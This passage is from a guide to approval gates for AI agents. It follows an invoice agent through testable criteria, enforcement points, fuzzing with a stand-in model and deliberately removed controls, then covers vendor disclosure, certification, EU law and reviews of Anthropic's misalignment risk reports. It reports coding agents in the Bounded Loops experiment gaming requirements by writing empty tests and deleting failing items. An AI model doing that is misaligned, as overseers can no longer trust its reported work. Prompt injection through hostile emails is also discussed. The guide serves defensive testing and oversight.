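A gate is useful only if an agent can fail it. Nearly any agent can pass a criterion such as "appropriate guardrails are in place", because it doesn't specify which guardrails or how to tell whether they work. AWS warns that approvers make inconsistent decisions when a checkpoint has no stated pass criteria.

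### The parts of a criterion

A criterion needs eight parts so that someone from outside the project can carry out the check and reach the same verdict as anyone else. The table shows these parts for the rule about suppliers' bank details.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What must be true? | The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details |
| Scope | Of which system? | Version 1.3 of the invoice agent, with its live permissions and all its tools |
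| Method | How will someone check? | A test program attempts the change by every listed route, on dummy suppliers |
| Pass condition | Which result is a pass? | No bank details change in 20,000 sequences of calls |
| Evidence | What can others inspect afterwards? | Every call and response, and the supplier records before and after |
| Independent checker | Who decides whether it passed? | An internal auditor who did not help build the agent |
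| Expiry | When does the result lapse? | After six months, or earlier if the tools, permissions or finance system change |
| Consequence of failure | What happens then? | The agent does not go live |

The team has to write down the pass condition and the consequence of failing before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, a team that finds three errors may decide that three is acceptable, and after a failure, people who have promised a launch date will argue for a mild consequence.

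Assessors in other fields use similar formats. NIST's (2021) procedures for assessing security controls set out objectives, statements for the assessor to check, and assessment methods and objects. Makers of safety-critical systems, such as air traffic control, write assurance cases, which link a claim to its evidence through an argument (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). The eight-part list adapts these formats to agents, but neither source proposes it.

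### Three vague criteria, rewritten

| Vague criterion | Testable criterion |
|---|---|
| Appropriate guardrails are in place | Whatever tool calls the agent issues, no email leaves for an address that is not on the supplier's file. One such email fails the gate |
| The agent is accurate | The agent drafts at most two wrong payments from 628 invoices, which an auditor picks at random from last quarter's and the developers have not seen |
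| Staff can intervene if necessary | A clerk stops the agent in the middle of a batch without the developers' help, and nothing the agent started takes effect more than five minutes later |

The email criterion is an invariant, so a single counterexample fails it. The accuracy criterion is a rate, so it allows some errors. The approver compares a confidence bound on the error rate with a threshold. The last criterion is a drill, a timed exercise that tests people as well as software. If a drill fails, the team can improve the procedure and try again, as long as the failed attempt stays on record.

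Writing a criterion as the wrong kind can change its meaning. For example, "The agent releases fewer than 1% of payments without approval" turns a prohibition on unapproved payments into an allowance of almost five a month.

### Thresholds and risk tiers

The threshold for a rate should come from the harm that the company can tolerate. Suppose the finance controller will accept two wrong payments a month, since suppliers normally refund them, and expects the clerks to miss 40% of wrong drafts. With 500 drafts a month, the highest acceptable error rate is:

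2 ÷ (500 × 0.40) = 1%

With two errors in 628 invoices, we can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. The threshold depends on how well the clerks review the agent's drafts. If they missed 80% of the wrong ones, it would have to fall to 0.5%.

A company with dozens of agents needs a quicker method, which is to sort actions into risk tiers by their consequences. The World Economic Forum asks organisations to align these tiers with the risk categories they already use, and sets no numbers itself. The manufacturing company might choose these:

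| Tier | Effect of one error | Highest error rate | Trials needed if none fails | Time to stop the agent | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Low | A colleague corrects it in minutes | 5% | 59 | 1 hour | Team manager |
| Medium | It could cost money, but a person checks first | 1% | 299 | 5 minutes | Finance controller |
| High | It costs money or binds the company, and nobody checks first | 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 minute | Chief financial officer |

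Drafting a payment belongs in the medium tier. An invariant has the same pass condition in every tier, because one counterexample disproves it, however small the harm. If the company needs an error rate far below 0.1%, testing becomes impractical, so the company should either take the action away from the agent or put an enforcement point in front of the action.

### Why a high score must not offset a failed invariant

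An agent can match nearly every invoice correctly and still release an unapproved payment. Averaging the two results into one score would hide that failure.

A benchmark's scoring can also hide policy violations. *NOMOS* (2026) presents software that turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, and tests it on retail customer-service tasks. Without the checks, 239 runs passed the benchmark, but 52 of them (22%) had broken a policy. With the checks, 229 runs passed and 11 had broken a policy. The share of all runs that passed without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, although the pass rate alone would suggest that the checks made the agent slightly worse.

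*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares two rules for deciding whether a coding agent may write to a file. One adds up weighted warning signs and blocks the action if the total reaches a threshold. The other blocks the action if any mandatory check fails or has no result. With the example weights, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. Zabolotnii also cites a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message if its total score reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 from that sign alone, so it gets through.

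Better weights can fix the scoring rule only by removing the trade-off. Zabolotnii proves that, when each warning sign is either present or absent and can occur alone, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight for the two rules to always agree. Any one warning sign is then enough to block the action.

Mandatory checks can miss faults that none of them covers. On 124 new cases written by another company's model, the stricter rule allowed 35 of 79 actions with a planted fault because no check covered those faults. All the cases were artificial, and they concerned single actions during a run, not the approval of a whole agent. But the same reasoning applies to approving an agent, so the completeness of the list of checks matters as much as the rule for combining their results.

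### Matching every action to an enforcement point

Reviewers can look for missing checks by listing every consequential action, with a separate row for each route to it, and writing down what enforces the limit, not counting instructions to the model.

| Consequential action | Authority record | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | Prohibited | The code that instructs the bank, which requires a clerk's approval of the current draft |
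| Change bank details on the edit screen | Prohibited | The finance system, which refuses edits from the agent's account |
| Change bank details by uploading a file | Prohibited | The upload service, which refuses supplier files from the agent's account |
| Draft a payment that differs from the order | Only with approval | The gateway, which compares the two and holds the draft for a clerk |
| Email an address that is not on file | Prohibited | The gateway, which takes the address from the supplier's record |
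| Promise a payment date, discuss a disputed sum or agree to new terms | Only with approval, or prohibited | |

The last cell is empty because the gateway cannot detect whether a sentence promises a payment date. The only safeguard is the instruction for the model to ask a clerk before making such a promise.

An evaluation suite could hide this gap. Suppose a test of 300 replies includes 20 to a supplier who asks when the money will arrive. The model consults a clerk in 19 of them and promises a date in the other. If every other reply is fine, the agent scores 299 out of 300, or 99.7%, even though it made an unauthorised promise in one of the 20 cases where the rule applied.

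The company can fill the cell by changing the reply tool. The model would choose between two fixed messages, one that acknowledges an invoice and one that asks for a missing order number. The gateway would hold any other text for a clerk. Suppliers would get stiffer replies, but the agent could no longer commit the company to anything by itself.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, use a more formal inventory. In their test system, an agent can cause 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces and 60 routes, and every route must pass through an enforcement point. They assume that an attacker controls the agent. When they planted faults in 24 copies of the inventory and its connections, their software rejected all 24. But neither the software nor the company's table can reveal a route that nobody registered. The table's rows should therefore come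 from the tools and permissions in the running system, not from the project's documents.

### Replacing the model with a test program

A filled cell shows only that someone intended to enforce a limit. To find out whether the limit holds, an engineer can replace the model with a program that issues any tool call it likes:

1. The engineer copies the surrounding system with the code, rules and permissions it will have in use, and connects the copy to a test bank and dummy suppliers. The tests in *aiAuthZ* (2026) likewise used the production code itself and not a re-creation of it.
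2. The engineer disconnects the model and connects a program that sends tool calls in the same format. The program reads the list of tools from the running system.
3. The program attempts every prohibited action, both through the tools and directly with the agent's login. It also sends ordinary calls with one detail changed, such as the amount or the account, then badly formed values, then calls in strange orders or at the same moment.
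4. After each call, separate software compares the test bank, the supplier records and the outgoing email with the invariants.
5. The program then submits 100 legitimate jobs.

The gate passes if no call breaks an invariant and all the legitimate jobs go through. Without the second condition, a gateway that refused everything would pass.

This is a fair test because a structural guarantee has to hold for every possible model, and the program counts as one. It can attempt more forbidden actions in an hour than a team of attackers could persuade a real model to attempt in weeks. The test checks whether the real code behaves like the simplified description that a model checker examined. A clean result does not prove the guarantee, because the program cannot try everything.

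Software testers call step 3 fuzzing, which means sending a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, but *ToFu* (2026), which applies fuzzing to agents' tools, points out that many faults in these tools don't cause crashes or similar signals. A payment to the wrong account, for example, doesn't crash anything, so step 4 compares effects with invariants.

Other researchers have used parts of the procedure to test their own defences. In *Parallax* (2026), each test case gives the exact tool call and the expected verdict. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports that its system blocked all 634 hostile calls, including some that changed the amount or recipient of a transfer. When the user's request was specific enough, the system also let all 100 legitimate runs through without prompting the user.

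*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) is the closest precedent. It sets out rules that the software around a model, called the harness, should obey, and tests many of them with scripted stand-ins for the model. Joshi then applied a 30-item checklist to his own harness, which met 11 items and failed 14, with five left untested. In one failure, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running to completion. The results cover only one developer's software, but he probably did not overstate its quality, since he reported 14 failures.

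Joshi warns that a stand-in misses a real model's timing, wording and habits, so this check cannot replace the evaluation suite. The check also cannot detect a breach of a rule that nobody wrote. None of these researchers made it a condition of approval, so using it as one extends their method.

### Removing a control on purpose

If the test program finds no violations, either the controls work or the test cannot detect a failure. The software that looks for unapproved payments might, for instance, be reading an empty log. To tell these apart, the engineer breaks something deliberately:

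1. Make a disposable copy of the system and disable one control, such as the approval check in the code that instructs the bank.
2. Run the whole gate again without changing it.
3. Confirm that the gate fails, and for the right reason. An unapproved payment should reach the test bank. A crash doesn't count.
4. Restore the control, confirm that the gate passes, and move on to the next control.

This is a form of mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to judge test suites. They plant one small fault in a program and check whether the suite detects it. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) applies the idea to software that governs agents at run time. When the researchers disabled five protections one at a time, between two and 15 of their 43 tests failed each time. They acknowledge that five faults are too few to show that the tests are adequate, but argue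 that one failure after a removal is more informative than a large number of tests.

Ordinary test suites often miss the loss of a safeguard. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten systems of cooperating agents. The best of three ordinary suites detected 72% of the faults when the researchers checked for any change in which agents and tools ran, and 56% when they checked for forbidden tool calls. The three suites detected only 19% to 28% of the faults that removed a restriction on a tool, though the tool remained out of reach after these removals, so no successful attack was missed. A fourth suite tested every listed agent, tool, restriction and handover. It caught every fault, as expected, because the faults were changes to the same list.

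Overlapping controls can keep a test suite from detecting that one of them is missing. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) studied 11 checks on software that keeps agents' chat sessions up to date. The checks passed a correct version and failed a version full of faults, which is how people usually validate a suite. Xu and Tao then removed the guard against duplicate events, but all 11 checks still passed because a guard against out-of-order events also blocked duplicates.

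Good security designs often have overlapping controls. If the gateway and the upload service both reject supplier files from the invoice agent, the bank details stay safe when either control is removed, and the gate should still pass. In that case, the engineer should test each control separately, then remove both and confirm that the gate fails.

Someone other than the test writer should plant the faults. Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the suite, and asked an outside reader who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten faults. The suite caught five. Of the rest, three made no difference with the suite's inputs, and two corrupted data that no check examined. Xu and Tao were studying how far a clean result counts as evidence for deployment, which is close to the question an approver faces. Requiring the gate to fail when a control is missing, as a condition of approval, goes one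 step further than their study.

### The World Economic Forum's profile

The Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (May 2026) is one of the more complete published schemes. It has seven sections, each with a completion test, and three phase gates: one before the team builds the controls, one before live use and one for continued operation. The table covers the tests that apply up to live use.

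| Section | Completion test, in brief | Can an agent fail it as written? | What would sharpen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The mission, limits and named owner have formal approval | Yes, if one is missing | Little |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, systems and data are on record, and the owner accepts the record | Only if something is obviously missing | Compare the record with what the agent's login can reach |
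| C. Authority and consequential events | Every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver | Yes, one event without an approver is enough | Take the list of events from the running tools |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Every limit has a technical enforcement point, and nobody can bypass the controls "in normal operation" | Yes for the first half, doubtful for the second | Replace "in normal operation" with "whatever tool calls the agent issues" |
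| E. Evaluation evidence | The agent meets the thresholds for its risk tier | Only after the organisation sets the thresholds | State the number of trials, the errors allowed and the confidence level |
| F. Monitoring | Alerts are live and detect, among other things, "suspicious or evasive behaviour" | Hardly | Stage a specific event and time the alert |
| G. Sign-offs | The required approvals and review dates are on record | Yes | Bar the agent's builders from accepting the risk |

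The profile's best feature is that it tests controls and evaluation evidence separately, and an agent must pass both tests at the gate before live use. An agent with excellent scores still fails if one limit has no enforcement point. The invoice agent would have failed at the design stage because of its empty cell. The Forum also rules out relying solely on AI-based oversight for any critical boundary. An approver can check this by looking at what enforces each boundary.

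The phrase "in normal operation" is the most serious weakness because it excludes attacks. The requirement that the design include "safeguards at each step in the system's progression" is too vague for any design to fail. The Forum also requires the organisation to be able to pause the agent and revoke its access "without delay", but sets no time limit, so two assessors could disagree about whether a 20-minute shutdown passes.

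*Launch readiness*, a page from an online guide to building agents, describes a simpler gate with five areas: evaluation results, attack testing, a responsible owner, operational controls and a commitment to maintenance. All five must pass, so even an agent that performs well fails if it has no owner or no way to switch it off. The page sets numerical thresholds for each risk tier, which makes it quicker to apply than the Forum's profile. However, its evaluation threshold is an overall pass rate, which an agent can meet while failing on the one action that matters. The owner signs the checklist, so a company would still want someone else to check the evidence.

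### Eight gates for the invoice agent

The manufacturing company has changed the reply tool and filled the empty cell. It writes eight gates, and the internal auditor runs them on the version that will go live.

| Gate | Kind | Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payments | Invariant | In 20,000 sequences of calls, no money leaves unless a clerk approved the draft's current supplier, account and amount | **One violation: fail** |
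| 2. Bank details | Invariant | No change in the same 20,000 sequences | None: pass |
| 3. Drafts | Invariant | No draft that differs from its order enters the payment queue without a clerk's approval | None: pass |
| 4. Replies | Invariant | No email leaves except a fixed message to the address on file or text that a clerk approved | None: pass |
| 5. Removed controls | Check on gates 1 to 4 | With each of six controls disabled in turn, the expected invariant fails | Six of six: pass |
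| 6. Matching | Rate | At most two wrong drafts from 628 invoices | One: pass |
| 7. Clerks' review | Rate | Clerks approve at most 13 of 50 planted wrong drafts | Nine: pass |
| 8. Shutdown | Drill | In three drills, one with the agent's owner away, nothing takes effect more than five minutes after the stop | Longest delay 2 minutes 40 seconds: pass |

Gate 6 assumes that clerks miss fewer than 40% of wrong drafts, and meeting the limit of 13 in gate 7 supports that assumption with 95% confidence. Ten of the planted drafts imitate the work of an agent that has obeyed a hostile email. No gate has a pass mark for resisting prompt injection, because the invariants must hold even when an injection succeeds.

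### The decision

The agent matched 627 of 628 invoices correctly (99.8%) and passed seven of eight gates (87.5%). It would have been approved on a scorecard with a pass mark of 85%.

Gate 1 failed on a single sequence. A clerk had approved a draft for €4,180. The finance system checked the approval, but the test program changed the amount before the system sent the instruction, so the test bank received an order to pay €41,800. The model checker had missed this fault because its description treated the check and the payment as one step.

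The developers object that this happened only once in 20,000 sequences and never with the real model. But that rate depends on how the test program generates sequences, so it can't be used to estimate how often the fault would occur in use. A supplier could trigger it by accident, by sending a corrected invoice just as a clerk approves the original. A dishonest supplier could keep sending corrections until one triggered it. The auditor records a failure, and the agent is not deployed.

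The company can either lock each draft from the approval check until the payment is sent, which means changing the finance system, or remove the agent's ability to edit drafts, so that corrected invoices go to a clerk. It chooses to remove the editing function because that takes only a day. It then runs all eight gates again, since removing a function may also change how the model handles corrections. The agent passes and goes live with less authority than the developers wanted. They can ask for the editing function again once the lock is ready.

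### Who may approve

The people who built the agent should supply the evidence but not judge it. Yu and colleagues describe the same separation for assurance cases, in which the developer prepares and reviews the case and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. For live operation, the Forum requires approval from both the deployment's owner and a person accountable for the risk, plus security or compliance staff where the tier requires them. It also wants a way to settle disagreements between the person who runs the agent and the person accountable for its risk.

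At the manufacturing company, the accounts-payable manager owns the deployment and requests approval, the auditor decides whether the agent has passed each gate, and the finance controller accepts or refuses the remaining risk. The controller may refuse an agent that has passed every gate, but may not change the auditor's "fail" to a "pass".

### Waivers with an end date

Organisations need a formal way to grant exceptions, because without one people will make them informally. Nearly half of the companies in EY's survey had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

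A waiver should name the gate, the reason, the temporary safeguard, the person who accepts the risk and the end date. Suppose the clerks had approved 15 of the 50 planted drafts, two over the limit. The finance controller could allow the agent to run for 30 days while a second clerk reviews every draft above €1,000 and the first clerks receive training. The agent's credential should expire on the thirtieth day, so the waiver ends even if everyone forgets it. A more senior person should have to approve any extension.

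The company should not waive a failed invariant, because nobody can say how much harm the failure would allow in 30 days. It can instead narrow the agent's authority until the invariant holds, as it did when it removed the editing function.

### What strict gates cost

Strict gates sometimes reject good agents. If the invoice agent's true error rate were 0.3%, well below the 1% threshold, it would still have about a 29% chance of making more than two errors in 628 invoices and being rejected. Testing 1,049 invoices and allowing up to five errors would give the same assurance and reduce that chance to about 10%, but someone would have to establish the correct answer for another 421 invoices.

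Tight controls can also break ordinary work. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files from an agent and passed a security review, but a later review found that it stopped some projects from reading their own settings. The model-replacement check ends with 100 legitimate jobs to catch this kind of failure.

Delay can also weaken the gates. AWS warns that requiring a person's sign-off for every change slows teams down and encourages them to bypass the process. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, from AWS, recommends automated gates for low-risk changes and review by specialists and business owners for high-risk ones. Once the company has built the test program, gates 1 to 5 can run overnight unattended, so people can spend their time on the clerks' review and the drills.

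### The objection that gates become paperwork

Critics can point to a long record of safety documents that nobody reads properly. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with that much material may check the presentation rather than the argument.

Even a short, precise criterion can be met in name only. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents had to satisfy the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. They kept a contract's required heading but reversed the obligation beneath it, wrote tests that checked nothing, and deleted items that failed a check instead of repairing them. A project team could likewise delete the row with the empty cell from the enforcement table, which is another reason to compile the rows from the running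 system.

The objection is strongest against gates that consist of documents and signatures. Gates 1 to 8 require someone to attempt a payment, plant a wrong draft or stop the agent, and the results fit on one page. These gates can still become less effective over time. AWS describes teams that never refresh their test data, so their scores stay high while real failures go unnoticed. A year without a failed gate might mean that the agents are good or that the tests have stopped working. The auditor can find out by disabling one control in a copy of the system each quarter, without telling the team which one, and asking them to run the gates.

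## Approval for clients, bought-in agents and changed versions

The manufacturing company could disable controls and rerun its gates because it had built the surrounding system. It also knew everyone who could direct the agent and decided when anything changed. Approvers often have less control. Some agents take requests from clients, some come from a vendor who keeps the code private, and nearly all depend on a model that its supplier will eventually replace.

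### Agents that serve clients

Suppose an accounting firm runs an invoice agent for 40 client companies and must keep each client's data from the other 39. A sound design takes the client's identity from the login and ignores any claim about it in the conversation. When someone from a client called Lindqvist signs in, the gateway attaches Lindqvist's identifier to every request in that session, and the database returns only records with that identifier. If the user types "I also work for Moreau", the agent still retrieves only Lindqvist's records, because the model cannot change the identifier.

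The firm can test this rule without the model by having a program use each client's credential to request every other client's records, in all 40 × 39 = 1,560 combinations. The firm should also check places the database rule doesn't cover, such as saved memory, stored answers and shared logs. It could put a different invented supplier name in each client's test records, run a week's work, and search everything the other clients receive for those names. Training is harder to check. If the firm or its vendor trains a shared model on clients' invoices, one client's prices could appear in another's replies, and database permissions would not prevent it.

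The firm should treat its clients' staff as untrusted users. CaMeL's protection depends on the user making an honest request, but a client's employee, or someone who has stolen that employee's password, can put the attack in the request itself. The gateway therefore has to check each action against the rights of the client that requested it.

Clients may also rely on what an agent tells them. The World Economic Forum distinguishes representational authority, which lets an agent act on an organisation's behalf, from decisional authority, which lets it make binding commitments. The organisation must grant decisional authority explicitly, but it can still be liable for a statement that nobody authorised. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the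 idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

An average error rate can hide a high error rate for one client. If the agent gets 0.5% of drafts wrong for 39 clients and 20% wrong for the fortieth, its overall rate is 0.99%, just inside a 1% limit, but the fortieth client gets 100 wrong drafts a month. To support a claim that every client's rate is below 1%, the firm would need at least 40 × 299 = 11,960 trials. It will probably have to concentrate its tests on clients whose invoices differ most from the others', and have a person check every new client's first few hundred drafts.

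Each client needs evidence about its own account. The firm can give Lindqvist its authority record, the gates with their pass conditions and results, and a log of everything the agent did with Lindqvist's data. It can also offer a trial account in which Lindqvist's auditor tries to reach another client's records. The firm has good reason to withhold other clients' logs and the details of successful attacks, but an independent auditor could inspect and report on them.

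### Three deployment contexts

The Forum sorts deployments by who controls identity and permissions.

| Context | Who sets the rules | Example | What the approver needs in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: one organisation | The organisation's own login and permission systems | The manufacturing company's invoice agent | Nothing beyond the organisation's own gates |
| Level 2: several organisations on one platform | The platform | The accounting firm's agent and its 40 clients | Tests of separation, and evidence about the platform |
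| Level 3: several organisations and platforms | No single authority | The invoice agent exchanges messages with a supplier's sales agent | Proof of whom each agent acts for, and records that both sides can audit |

The manufacturing company's agent is at Level 1 and still reads strangers' emails, so a low level doesn't mean that everything an agent reads is trustworthy.

At Level 3, two agents may work under different limits. For example, the supplier's agent might be allowed to agree to a new delivery date by itself, while the invoice agent has to ask a clerk. The supplier might then take an automatic acknowledgement from the invoice agent as consent. The Forum raises this problem with the example of a buyer's and a vendor's agent, but does not propose a general rule. It also discusses an "agent passport", a machine-readable statement of an agent's identity and authority that other organisations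 could verify. Without one, the company can treat the other agent's messages like any outside email and let only named people agree to terms.

### What a buyer can establish without the vendor

If the manufacturing company had bought its invoice agent, it could not have read the code. It could still have assumed that the whole product may request anything, which is the assumption made about the model in the definition of a structural guarantee. The surrounding system is then whatever the company still controls, mainly its finance system and its firewall. If the finance system refuses every change to bank details from the product's account, the product cannot change those details, however the vendor wrote it. The company can check this by connecting its own test program with the product's credential.

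This method can't protect information that the product is allowed to read. Once an invoice reaches the vendor's servers, the company's permissions no longer apply to that copy, and the company has to rely on the vendor's evidence and the contract.

| Question | What the vendor holds | What the buyer can do alone | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent make mistakes? | Test tasks, results and transcripts | Run its own invoices through a trial account | Results for the version on sale, and permission to test it |
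| What can it reach? | The design of its servers and the tools that run there | Restrict the account and firewall, then attempt prohibited actions | A current list of server-side tools and subcontractors |
| Who else could see the data? | Its separation rules, storage and training practices | Try to read one trial account from another | No training on the data, a deletion date and a right to audit |
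| Can the buyer stop it? | Jobs waiting on its servers | Withdraw the credential and time the last effect | A deadline for cancelling those jobs |
| When will it change? | Its release plans | Rerun a fixed set of invoices every night | Notice of changes, and access to the old version meanwhile |

Notice of changes may be the most valuable of these terms, because the buyer's own results lose their value when the product changes. Thirty days' notice, with the old version still available, would give the buyer time to rerun the gates.

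### What vendors disclose

Buyers can't expect to find much of the vendor's evidence in public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (eight per agent). Enterprise agents, which companies buy to automate office work, had the largest gaps, with no information in 66% of these fields, compared with 44% for chat agents.

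Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented outside testing. Four had a system card (a report on tests and safeguards) for the agent itself. For most of the rest, any published evaluation covered the underlying model but not the agent's tools and permissions. Four autonomous agents came with no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

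HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, have several compliance certifications and have undergone a security test, according to Staufer and colleagues, but HubSpot publishes neither the test's method nor its results. By default, a person must approve the agents' actions, but an agent triggered automatically by an event can run without approval. HubSpot's software also selects the model, so a buyer could have trouble recording which model it had approved.

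The researchers examined public documents and did not test the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments. A buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement may learn far more, and some vendors have probably published more since. Buyers can still use the index as a list of questions to ask a vendor.

### What certificates attest

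Certificates are more common than test results, since 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means an auditor found the policies, roles and operational controls the standard requires. It doesn't include an error rate for any agent or establish that an agent cannot release a payment. ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports have the same limit, because they concern an organisation's information security.

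AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to what an approver needs because it was written for agents and certification includes repeated technical tests. However, the testers examine the agent as the vendor has set it up, and can't know which permissions a particular buyer will grant. The World Economic Forum also warns that a system made entirely of certified agents could still break a policy through the way those agents interact. A buyer should check which product, version and period the certificate covers.

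### Legal requirements and standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not matching supplier invoices. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

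Those duties now start later than planned. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing EU product law. A stand-alone system already on the market by the first date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A record of every change will therefore also have legal value, because it can show whether a modification was substantial.

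According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), deployers must already support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although a country must set up its authority before it can use them. The Omnibus gave providers more time to mark AI-generated content, but the law firm VdA distinguishes this from deployers' own transparency duties. Since August, providers have had to design their systems so that anyone dealing directly with one knows it is AI, unless this is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents, so a buyer should check what suppliers and clients will be told.

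In the United States, NIST's standards are voluntary. Its AI centre, CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose subjects include agents' security and identity. The World Economic Forum cites earlier NIST guidance that recommends realistic tests before deployment and evidence tied to the released version.

Banks in the EU have stricter rules for the technology they buy in. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for its compliance when it uses an outside technology supplier. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving the supplier. Other companies could sensibly ask for the same contract terms.

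### Which evidence the approval relies on

AI developers make a similar decision when they let their own staff use a new model, sometimes before anyone outside has access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. Such reviews can matter a great deal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin pointed out that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and that one of its compliance frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers Claude's role in development ordinary business and defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

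The August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It divided the argument into separate claims about what the models can do in secret, whether they are misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

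Limited capability stops being a reason for approval once a more capable model arrives, whereas a working safeguard might last longer. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. If an approval said only "risk: low", readers could not tell that the next model might invalidate it.

METR's other reviews this year also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while disagreeing about the support for them:

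- METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns Anthropic's February report. The reviewers thought its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.
- In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, some of the reviewers' confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody can have that kind of evidence before a launch.
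- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, the reviewers agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The reviewers' access differed too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR also had extensive non-public data. A buyer who receives an outside assessment of an agent should ask what the assessors could see and who could have blocked publication.

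The invoice agent could also owe some of its apparent safety to a weak model. Suppose it accepts an instruction hidden in an email but is not capable enough to find the upload route to suppliers' bank details. Its record looks clean until the company installs a better model. The finance controller's approval should therefore state its grounds, for example:

| Claim | Evidence the approval relies on | When that evidence lapses |
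|---|---|---|
| No payment leaves without approval | A check in the code that instructs the bank | The payment system or its routes change |
| Fewer than 1% of drafts are wrong | One error in 628 invoices, with a named model version | The model, instructions or mix of invoices change |
| Clerks miss fewer than 40% of wrong drafts | Nine misses among 50 planted drafts | The screen, the staff or the kind of error changes |

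The controller can also state that the approval does not depend on the model resisting prompt injection. If a later change makes that untrue, someone should notice the contradiction.

### What survives a change

A structural guarantee covers every possible model, so it can remain valid when a new model makes the behavioural results unreliable. A new tool can invalidate both the guarantee and the behavioural results, because it may open an unchecked route and gives the model another choice at every step.

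| Change | Behavioural results | Structural guarantees | Gates to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Lapse | Hold, unless a control relies on the model | 6 and 7 |
| New instructions or a different reasoning setting | Lapse | Hold | 6 and 7 |
| New tool | Lapse | Lapse until someone lists the routes again | All |
| Wider permissions for an existing tool | May hold | Lapse for the resources affected | 1 to 5 |
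| Update to the finance system | Hold if the tools return the same data | Lapse where that system enforces a rule | 1 to 5, and 8 |
| New country or type of document | Lapse for the new cases | Hold if no new system is involved | 6 and 7 |
| New group of users | Lapse | Lapse if they assumed trusted users | All |

Gate 7, which tests the clerks' review, is easy to overlook when only the model changes. A better model may make fewer mistakes but more plausible ones, and the clerks may then catch a smaller share of them. A model update can also come with other changes, such as a new tool that runs on the supplier's servers, and the company then has to approve the tool as well as the model.

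An agent may need re-approval even without a planned change to the system. The World Economic Forum lists incidents, drift in the agent's behaviour, new jurisdictions and a change of risk tier as triggers, in addition to scheduled reviews. The company could add the departure of the agent's accountable owner. The Forum also wants a person to review updates before they take effect.

A supplier may change a model without changing its name, so the company should request a fixed version where one is available. Testing the agent each night on 100 invoices that it normally handles correctly gives some further protection. If an unannounced change gave the agent a 5% chance of failing on each invoice, the probability of at least one failure that night would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. With a 1% chance of failing on each invoice, the probability would be only 63%, so small declines could take several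 nights to show up.

### Routing and fallback models

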